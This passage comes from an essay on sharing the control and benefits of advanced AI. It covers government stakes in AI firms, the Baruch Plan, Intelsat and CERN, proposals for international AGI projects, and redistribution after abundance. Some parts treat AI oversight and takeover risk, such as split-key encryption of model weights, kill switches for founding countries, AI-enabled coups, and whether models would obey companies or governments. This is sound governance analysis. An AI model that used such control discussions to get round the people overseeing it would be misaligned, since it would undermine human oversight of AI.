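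The government already faces this temptation because it taxes profits. Federal corporate tax gives it 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit an AI company makes. A 5% stake would raise that to about 25 cents, which seems unlikely to corrupt a regulator who was honest before, but a 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. At Anthropic's offer price, half of the company would be worth about $700 billion. If a safety order like the one in June cut the share price by 10%, the public fund would lose $70 billion, or about $200 for every American, and the president would have to explain the loss to people expecting a cheque.

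Norway's government owns two thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, and takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, yet a separate agency enforces strict safety rules on its platforms. Norway has also kept looking for new oil while promising to fight climate change. Its experience suggests that a state can enforce safety in an industry while owning much of it, but may find it very hard to decide that the industry should shrink or slow down. For anyone who thinks AI development may need to pause, the decision to slow down matters more than the enforcement of safety rules.

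In his bill, Sanders tries to answer the objection by making public safety one of the fund's goals and forbidding the fund to rescue a failing company. The ban covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. The commission might also be more willing to object than a regulator, since it could do so in the boardroom before a model was released. Non-voting shares would be a simpler protection against meddling, but they would leave every decision about AI with the people who make it now.

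Giving the government votes creates a different danger, because one commission would choose directors at every large AI company in the country. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct, but a president who controlled it would have allies on all the boards. Having several AI suppliers would then offer much less protection against a coup. Congress could reduce the risk by letting one body collect the dividends and dividing the votes among several others, or among citizens chosen by lot.

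Giving the shares to individuals would avoid creating a single powerful owner, but only while people kept their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, as would letting people sell the yearly dividend but not the share.

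### Companies that leave, and people who live elsewhere

A company could try to escape Sanders's tax by moving abroad. The bill would generally keep treating it as American if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in its new country. Once the fund had its shares, moving would achieve little, because the fund would still own half of the company.

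Sanders's tax would be easier for new companies to avoid. An entrepreneur who expects to lose half of her company when its AI sales pass $200 million might start it in London, or sell it when sales reach $190 million. Economists like a one-time tax on existing wealth because nobody can avoid it by changing what they have already done. But investors have to believe that the tax won't happen again, and Sanders's version would be imposed again on every company that grew large enough. Korinek and Lockwood note that people also object to a one-time wealth tax as expropriation.

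It would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. If a company worth $100 billion sold $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, it would have to give the fund the same number for free. The fund would gain $5 billion and the existing private shareholders would lose $5 billion. Companies would borrow instead where they could, which would make them more likely to fail in a bad year. Altman's 5% would do much less of this damage, and so would a fund that used tax revenue to buy its shares at the market price.

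None of these American plans offers anything to the 96% of the world's people who live outside the United States. Sanders's bill justifies the tax on the grounds that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, but it reserves the money for people in the United States. A Kenyan novelist whose books were used to train a model would get nothing. If the whole world shared the $7 trillion equally, each person would have about $850, and a 5% payout would be $43 a year. That would hardly change an American's life, but it would be more than a week's income for hundreds of millions of people.

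Other governments can do some of this themselves. Kenya can charge VAT on the AI services that Kenyans buy, even if every data centre is in Texas. Norway's fund already owns shares in the big American technology companies, and any country with savings could buy some too. But a tax on local spending raises little in poor countries, and the countries with the least savings are mostly those whose workers would have the least to fall back on.

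## Should one international body build or hold these technologies?

A treaty could give poorer countries a share of the income from AI. In 1946 the United States proposed a much more far-reaching treaty on nuclear technology, under which an international authority would have owned or managed every plant able to make material for a bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. They thought inspectors could never be sure that a country with its own uranium plants wasn't making weapons, so they proposed an international authority. It would own and control all the world's uranium and thorium mines, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. It would also run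 the dangerous plants and spread them around the world so that no country held most of them if the scheme collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations (UN) on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies but kept the central arrangement. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, proposes that the authority own or manage everything dangerous and license and inspect the rest. This would have made inspection simpler, because any uranium plant run by a country would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out what the uranium was for. The authority would also have been the only body allowed to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than anyone who might cheat.

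Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, but he insisted that no country should be able to do so in these cases.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. The first step was a survey of Soviet resources, so the Americans would learn valuable secrets early and could withdraw before giving up much. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries destroying their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws,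 and the Security Council veto would remain.

On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked how inflexible the Americans had been.

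A more flexible negotiator would probably have failed too. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given the bomb up. The United States was sending its soldiers home and wouldn't surrender its bombs while it feared the Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". They also think the disputed veto was probably worthless, because the only real penalty for a great power was war. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) notes that it was much weaker than the body proposed in the Baruch Plan.

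An agreement on AI would be harder. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop AI, that it is already in use throughout the economy, and that people have not seen its danger as they saw the bomb's in ruined cities. More bombs add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, while more AI might remain useful. However, the most advanced chips are a rough equivalent of uranium for AI, because only a few companies can make them. Nanofactories would have no such equivalent, since they would run on common chemicals. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology therefore wanted its proposed administration to control what the machines could make.

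### Two bodies that worked

Governments have had more success with technologies for phone calls or scientific research. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat, a satellite organisation, in 1964. Members invested in Intelsat, paid to use its satellites, and received a return on their investment and free access to its inventions. An American company managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

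Each country's votes depended on its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement for some of those decisions fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it.

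The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone, but it chose to share because it wanted influence in developing countries and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a network that served only rich ones. It also promised to renegotiate the terms later, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its members privatised it in 2001, after competitors had appeared and the Cold War ended.

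Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and it has no shareholders. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its employees had invented. Other people made fortunes from the web, and CERN collected no royalties. A similar laboratory for AI could give everyone access to its discoveries and still leave most of the income to whoever owned the chips.

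### Three designs for AI

People use "CERN for AI" to mean quite different things. The version closest to CERN is a laboratory where governments pay for the computing power and researchers publish what they find. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase for something quite unlike CERN, a partnership with private companies to build large computing centres.

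Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and warns that many of its details are probably wrong. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10% for free, and other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. The project would hire one or more existing developers to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training runs outside it.

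The United States could decide most votes alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the model or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote, so if they bought all 23% of the shares available to them, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority. It would still need five other founders to agree.

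Votes might not stop a government from seizing the data centres on its territory. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, so Forethought suggests encrypting the model's weights, giving each founding country a part, and requiring two thirds of the founders to unlock them. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches. These safeguards are more convincing than a voting rule, but if any one leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand's prime minister, or someone blackmailing the prime minister, could stop the whole project.

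*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive design. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Cloud companies would block anyone else's training runs above about 10²⁴ calculations. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 had already used around twenty times that much, so the limit would have stopped other companies from training models like it. Forethought's limit, published more than two years later, is a thousand times higher. Member countries would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out.

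MAGIC's researchers would work in isolated buildings, would face prison for leaking secrets, and would build more capable systems only after making the current ones safe. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms would let people train dangerous models with less computing power, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit. They deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the proposal.

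| | Who pays | Who votes | Who uses the results | Who gets the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat in 1964 | Member countries | Members, by telephone traffic | Members | Members, by investment |
| CERN | Member countries, by national income | Members, one vote each | Anyone | Nobody |
| CERN for AI, research version | Governments | Governments | Researchers, then anyone | Whoever turns the research into products |
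| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and private investors | Governments, by shares | Members, and countries in good standing with some restrictions | Shareholders, including countries in good standing |
| MAGIC | Member countries | Not specified | Members, after safety checks | Members, "equitably" |

MAGIC has no voting rule, which is a serious gap. *Taking control* (2023) says the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but that could mean one vote per country, one vote per person or a veto for the countries with the most chips. People in Tuvalu would prefer the first, people in India the second and people in the United States the third.

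### One project or several?

A single project with no competitors could pause to fix a safety problem without being overtaken. A developer with a competitor six months behind would lose its lead if it paused for a year. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. A single project would also need only one set of safety rules.

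But whoever captured that project would have no rival to stop them. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of being captured by someone who would abuse it. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one is captured rises to about 23%, but the chance that all five are is about one in three million. Several projects are therefore much safer if the others can restrain a captured one, while a single project is safer if a captured one could quickly overwhelm the rest. The answer depends on whether a short lead would give a project a decisive advantage.

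Power may also be less widely spread than the number of projects suggests. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best models. Copies of each model would share values, so around ten artificial minds would decide almost everything. He wants democratic processes for choosing those values, which would be necessary whether there was one project or five.

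Forethought's project would also speed AI up at first. To get well ahead of everyone else, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought would gladly accept AGI sooner in exchange for more control over it. The trade is risky because the larger runs come first, and the members might then disagree about when to pause. Each extra member also gives spies another way in. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multinational project couldn't stop the technology from spreading and that this alone might defeat the idea.

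### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some Americans would rather their government built advanced AI alone. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. A national project would have one chain of command and wouldn't have to wait for eight other governments. It could also pool chips now divided among competing companies.

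The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a mixed precedent for secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the army kept the project's nature secret even though about 130,000 people worked on it. The American public didn't know, but Soviet spies worked inside the project, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one. Kokotajlo says security staff at AI companies have told him that China has probably already penetrated those companies. A government could guard AI models better than companies do, but it couldn't be sure of keeping other countries from getting them.

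An American crash programme to reach superintelligence first might also push China into a race, which Rendall and colleagues don't think it is yet bent on winning. The president would direct both the only American project and the army, which would remove much of the outside resistance a coup would face. Forethought prefers an international project to an American one partly for this reason, since each member would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. It is less sure that an international project would be better than well-regulated private companies, because the project would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power.

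A national project seems the worst of these options for anyone worried about concentrated power. Its main advantage is that one government could start it without anyone else's agreement. Forethought's plan is meant to keep some of that advantage by giving the United States a majority, but the United States would still have to accept foreign kill switches on its soil. Other countries might get such terms by threatening to withhold chips or the machines that make them, but only while the United States still needs their suppliers.

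### What governments have agreed so far

No project like these exists. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is a voluntary American agreement. It covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It provides only weak oversight because nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not change access, ownership or direction. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

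An executive order from June comes closer to controlling access. Newsday (2026) reported that the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. The details were confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump in September to publish them because the government gets access to the models before the public does. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether officials use that month to protect people or to gain an advantage.

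After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that the Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement refers only to an AI dialogue. Neither measure gives either country any of the four kinds of control over the other's AI. The channel is still worth having, because a quick explanation of a strange cyberattack could prevent a war.

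A binding agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Kokotajlo thinks it would be relatively easy to track where most of the chips are and whether they are switched on. It is harder to tell whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and harder still to do so without exposing state secrets. Inspectors under Baruch's plan would have had a simpler job, because uranium plants don't also run civilian services such as banking, as chips do.

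The UN has even less power over AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can tell a small country without its own experts what the technology does, but it can't inspect a data centre or order anyone to change a model. By contrast, the American government cut off Fable's foreign users in June just by sending a letter.

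### What would everyone else get?

Countries without a frontier developer would receive some money under Forethought's plan. Half of the free 10% would be divided equally among the countries in good standing and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, the payments would look like this:

| Country | Population | Yearly payment | Per person |
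|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $263 million | $26,300 |
| Kenya | 55 million | $607 million | $11 |
| India | 1.45 billion | $9.3 billion | $6.40 |

The American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, though Americans would have paid for more than half of the project. Dividing the money purely by population would give each Kenyan and Indian $12.50. That would be very little if AGI had destroyed the export industries that paid their wages, but the payments would grow with the project's profits.

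To stay in good standing, a country must not attack a member or train a model above the limit without permission. Most countries couldn't train one anyway, so they would give up little at first. In return, they would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. If a country refused, the project would shut it out of AI-related trade. A poor country would find this bargain attractive, partly because the alternative is so bad.

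Knowledge would be easier to share than profits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to start with narrow scientific systems, and if one produced a new cancer treatment, describing it to other countries would cost almost nothing. They cite the TRIPS agreement, a trade treaty on intellectual property, as evidence that such sharing works for medicines. TRIPS is a poor example because it required most developing countries to grant patents on drugs, and in 2001 those countries had to win a separate declaration confirming that they could license cheaper copies without the patent owner's consent.

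Intelsat offers a better precedent. Its rules against price discrimination meant that when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. An AI project could adopt the same rule and charge a clinic in Nairobi no more than a hospital in Boston. But the low prices were also one reason rich countries lost interest in Intelsat, because they gave up revenue they could have collected from poorer customers.

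None of this would give poor countries much say. Forethought would put all of the project's data centres on the founders' territory, and the founders would help decide who was in good standing. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have seats on the project's board. India's free shares would be 0.93% of the total and Kenya's about 0.06%. Either country could buy more, but Forethought estimates that the largest single training run by the end of the decade will cost $1 trillion, and 1% of that is $10 billion.

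## Must control be shared before abundance arrives?

If Forethought's project went well, an ordinary Kenyan might become richer than most Americans are now and still have almost no say over the project. Many people would call that a good future. Others believe a future can be good for most people only if those people get a share of control before the technology matures.

Three different arguments can lead to that belief:

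- Freedom: people who live at somebody else's mercy are not living well, however much they own.
- Sharing: people without control won't get much of the new wealth, or won't keep it.
- Timing: people who have no control when the technology matures will never be able to get any.

The belief needs the timing argument, because otherwise people could wait and win control later. It also needs at least one of the other arguments, to show that control matters. The belief is a very strong claim, because a single plausible good future without early sharing would refute it. The weaker view that such a future is unlikely is much harder to refute.

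### Living on somebody's goodwill

The freedom argument comes from republican philosophy (unrelated to the American party). In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination, where domination means that somebody has the power to interfere in your choices at will, whether or not they ever use it. A slave with a kind master might do as he likes all day, but he is still a slave because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit used this example to object to the common view that someone is free if nobody interferes with them.

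Suppose the family that owns Corvane gives every household $50,000 a year. It has never missed a payment, but no law requires it to pay. A teacher writes an article criticising the family but doesn't send it because she is worried about her mortgage. Although nobody has threatened her, Pettit would say she is less free than somebody with half the income and a legal right to it.

In his 2018 talk, Drexler gave a more practical reason for caring about other people's wealth and security: they "tend to be used at our expense". For Pettit, the teacher has a problem even if the rich family never abuses its position, whereas Drexler's reason applies only if it does.

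The remedy would mostly be oversight. The teacher needs a court that can order the family to pay and a government that will enforce the order, but not shares in Corvane or a vote on what its machines make.

This is a good argument that dependence is bad, but it can't show that a rich, dependent society would be bad overall. A mother whose child might die of malaria could reasonably choose the family's money over her independence. Billions of people already depend on governments or employers they can't challenge, and a cure for malaria would still improve their lives. The argument also doesn't imply that control must be shared before abundance arrives, since parliament could give the teacher a legal right to her payment years later.

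### What a thousandth of the wealth would buy

The argument for sharing control is that owners and rulers might otherwise keep most of the income from machines, and would have less reason to look after people whose work they didn't need. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds a reason that applies even if no one is greedy.

Most people would like to see the end of malaria, but few would pay for it alone. Suppose a thousand people have a dollar each, and each person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending it on a hobby and 0.01 from every dollar that anyone spends on malaria. Acting alone, they all choose their hobbies. If they agree to spend their dollars on malaria, everyone gets 10 units instead of 1. But if one man owned all thousand dollars, he would have nobody to make an agreement with and would spend everything on his hobby. Forethought tried various assumptions about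 what people want, and under most of them, spreading power and helping people coordinate raised spending on goods that everyone values. It says it is "massively uncertain" about what people will want in the long run, and warns that they might agree on a bad goal.

The main reply is that owners could be quite selfish and still give away enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers whether a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, would let the poor "live like kings". He mentions a strong objection, but the arithmetic is impressive.

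Suppose world output grows a thousandfold from $120 trillion, the population stays at 8 billion, and the poorest half's share of output falls from 8%, which is close to current estimates, to 0.1%.

| | Today | After the growth |
|---|---|---|
| World output | $120 trillion | $120,000 trillion |
| Poorest half's part | 8% | 0.1% |
| Average income, poorest half | $2,400 | $30,000 |
| Average income, richest half | $27,600 | $30 million |

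The poorest half's share of total income falls by a factor of 80, but their average income rises more than twelvefold. Any share above 0.008% would leave them better off than before. This is a serious objection to the view that most people need control to become comfortable.

The example leaves out several things, including the price of land. If the richest half kept spending the same fraction of its income on land, and the supply of land stayed fixed, rents would rise about a thousandfold. A plot that now rents for $100 a year would rent for about $100,000, more than three times a poor person's income. Taller buildings or settlements in space might help, and poor people who already owned land would do well.

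The population might also grow. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Nick Bostrom's book about life after superintelligence, complains that Bostrom raises this danger without explaining how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be. A population that doubled every 25 years would use up the whole thousandfold gain in ten doublings, or 250 years. Alexander points out that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let one person have thousands of children. If everyone received a basic income, somebody would have to limit the number of children, which would give them enormous power.

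Growth can't give everyone high status either. In Greenberg's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. He says people have used most past productivity gains to consume more, often to outdo one another, instead of working less. Status would be a more serious problem for poorer people. The average income of the richest half would rise from about 12 times that of the poorest half to 1,000 times, and some people would find it humiliating to live on gifts that the givers barely noticed.

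The same gap would affect politics. If everyone spent 1% of their income on political causes, a typical member of the richest half would spend $300,000 a year and a typical member of the poorest half $300.

Finally, somebody could stop the payments. If they have a 99% chance of continuing each year, they have a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. If the payments stopped, people who had given up their farms and trades might have much less than the $2,400 they started with. The small-transfer argument shows that generosity would be cheap, but people without control would need it to last for the rest of their lives.

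### Would a winner bother to take everything?

Drexler thinks that powerful parties would have good reasons of their own to share. He calls a future in which nearly everyone is much better off "Paretotopia", after Vilfredo Pareto, the economist who gave his name to changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. His argument uses a common assumption about money, that doubling your resources is worth the same however much you have. Economists represent this with a logarithm, so the value of going from resources of Q₀ to Q is

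ln(Q / Q₀)

Suppose two countries each start with half the world's resources. When the total grows, one of them can accept half of the new total or try to take 90%. If it tries and fails, it ends up with what it had at the start.

| Growth in total resources | Value of half | Value of 90% | Chance of success that justifies trying for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | Above 41% |
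| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | Above 80% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | Above 92% |

A country should try to take 90% if growth is modest, even if it will probably fail. But if growth is thousandfold, it should accept half unless it is almost certain to win, and it would need to be even more certain if failure meant nuclear war.

However, the extra value of taking 90% is 0.59 in every row, so growth gives the country more to lose but leaves the larger share just as attractive. Drexler acknowledges this limitation of the logarithm in a footnote, and answers that real people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. That seems right for personal comfort, but not necessarily for a government that measures itself against its rival.

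The argument is weakest when one party is far stronger than the rest, which is when people most need it. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be 99% sure of winning, and by this reasoning should take the 90%. The poorest half of humanity would be even less able to make it risky for someone to grab everything. Drexler also concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". He believes that good defences could keep unequal parties safe from one another but says this needs more investigation. Phoenix's view that nanofactories would favour attackers is a reason to doubt that defences could do this.

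The argument also works only if governments consider the whole thousandfold gain and make one decision about it. If resources grow by half at a time, reaching that gain takes about seventeen steps, and at each step a country that looks no further faces the temptation in the table's first row. Drexler therefore wants people from rival countries to draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that the agreements are ready when AI shocks governments into reconsidering their policies. He wants much of the bargaining done early, though he doesn't think everyone needs an equal share of control before abundance arrives.

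### When would it be too late?

The timing argument depends on lock-in, a distribution of power or wealth that nobody can change in practice. Alexander was replying to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that predicts lock-in of wealth. Like Trammell and Patel, the essay says AI will make it harder for new founders to overtake the old rich. It adds that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes will grow at the same rate and keep their relative sizes. Its best case is a much richer but "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where people matter only because of what they or their relatives did before AGI.

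Political lock-in would be worse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei argues that a government could use AI to find dissenters before they organised and to command weapons that never refuse an order. He doesn't think a balance of power between countries would solve this, because governments could deter one another while their own citizens, without comparable AI, couldn't overthrow them. A dictator's death has sometimes given a country a chance to change how it is governed, as Franco's did in Spain in 1975, but Amodei also thinks AI could greatly lengthen human life, which could delay that chance.

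Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that wealth would stay locked in. One, which Alexander considers "pretty likely", is that voters would tax it. They tolerate large fortunes partly because the economy needs investors, and might be less patient with immortal billionaires who did nothing. If each year a fortune grew by 20% and the government then took a quarter of it, the fortune would halve in less than seven years. Voters could therefore correct even extreme inequality fairly quickly, as long as they could still elect a government that could collect the tax.

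British history offers some support for waiting to share control until after abundance arrives, but it is poor evidence about a time when factories wouldn't need workers. Britain had steam-powered factories by the 1780s, but most men couldn't vote until the 1884 reform, and women couldn't vote on equal terms until 1928. Factories needed workers throughout that period.

The timing argument is therefore much stronger for oversight than for ownership. A democracy can redistribute shares later, but people who have lost the power to overrule their rulers may have no peaceful way to get it back. As an early step, Alexander suggests that the White House ask AI companies whether their models would obey the company or the government if the two disagreed. He thinks the government could easily get the companies to agree now that the models should obey the government. That would protect the public against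 a company but not against a president planning a coup, so it would be safer to have the models respect courts and legislatures too.

Settling too much too early is also dangerous. If governments had permanently divided the world's future wealth in 1900, the empires would have written the terms, and most people in their colonies would have had no vote. A settlement made today would likewise reflect today's distribution of power. This is a good reason to protect people's ability to change the arrangement instead of trying to make it permanent.

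### Two good futures and the question they postpone

In an earlier, more hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten, and asks whether everyone would have access to the results. He notes that output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the rich countries while doing little for the poor ones. He is more confident that AI can invent cures than that it can close this gap.

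His plan would share the benefits early but not the control. A coalition of democracies would use a lead in AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer the benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy. This might be much better than the outcome he fears, in which a dictatorship wins. But a country that received medicines on those terms, like the teacher, would have to wonder what it could safely say about its suppliers.

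Amodei leaves the question of ownership for later. He expects the present economic system to stop making sense eventually, and thinks society will need to discuss what replaces it, perhaps with a basic income as a small part of the answer. He was more worried when he wrote *The Adolescence of Technology*. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American output, which would be $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote the essay, and Amodei could imagine AI producing fortunes in the trillions. He fears democracy might stop working once the economy no longer needs most citizens.

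He proposes progressive taxes and more philanthropy, but regards them as stopgaps until AI can help people restructure markets. If the timing argument is right, this is risky, because a few companies, including his own, would control the AI that provides this help. He does list AI companies among the possible threats and says they need close scrutiny.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) deliberately sets aside the question of whether control must be shared before abundance arrives. He asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, "govern it well" and make good use of the wealth. The book is about what would give life meaning if nobody's effort were needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he treats fair distribution by a government as a feature of "shallow" utopias, where scarcity remains but people handle it better.

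Bostrom describes the challenge in such a world as "not technological but philosophical and spiritual", which leaves out politics. He is free to choose his assumptions, and he isn't arguing that control is unimportant. In the interview he suggests that people could set themselves artificial goals, much as golfers do. That would be a pleasant way to live if people could count on their income and safety, but whether they could is in dispute.

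### A share of the solar system for everyone

Wealth that nobody owns yet should be easier to share. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper from around 2017, argue that people will need capital once their skills are worthless, and that taking it from its present owners causes political opposition. Most land on Earth already has owners, but space has vast unclaimed resources.

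They revive a proposal from *Engines of Creation* called Inheritance Day. On a chosen date, every living person would receive an equal, permanent and tradable share of the universe's unclaimed resources. The distribution would happen only once, and people would provide for their descendants out of their own shares. One eight-billionth of the sun's output alone is more than 2,000 times humanity's current energy use.

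An agreement like this, if it held, would prevent the outcome Davidson feared, in which a leading country claims most of the solar system for itself. It would also prevent a wasteful race to occupy each asteroid first. Peterson and colleagues cite a theorem associated with the economist Ronald Coase, which states that if ownership is clear and trading costs nothing, people will trade until resources are used efficiently, whoever owned them at the start. But an efficient outcome could still leave a few buyers with nearly everything.

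Peterson and colleagues would put most of the shares in a trust and release them gradually, as parents do for young heirs, to protect people from selling too soon. This should help avoid what happened with Russia's vouchers, though it would give the trustees great power in the meantime. Peterson and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but dividing planets, asteroids and sunlight among eight billion people is much harder.

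A person born the day after Inheritance Day would get nothing except through their family. By Alexander's figures, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later if investments grew a thousandfold in that time. Even an equal division could therefore create a large and lasting gap between people alive on the day and people born afterwards to parents who had spent their shares.

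The shares might also be worth little when people first need them. A claim that will pay $1 million in 50 years is worth about $140,000 today if other investments earn 4% a year, but only about $110 if they earn 20%. Fast growth would therefore reduce the present value of distant wealth just as people were losing their jobs. They would probably still need a basic income in the meantime, and Peterson and colleagues accept that one could exist alongside the plan.

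The law would have to change too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but American law since 2015 has let companies own the resources they extract there. A company could therefore use up an asteroid without claiming to own it. Amending the treaty would be easier now than after large-scale mining has begun, because few people have much to lose yet.

Enforcement is the hardest part. Drexler's original proposal was conditional on active shields protecting people from aggression and theft. Without such protection, whoever had the most powerful spacecraft could ignore everyone else's shares. Inheritance Day would spread ownership early, but the shares would be worth something only if their owners, or a government that answered to them, could stop the strongest party from taking what it wanted.
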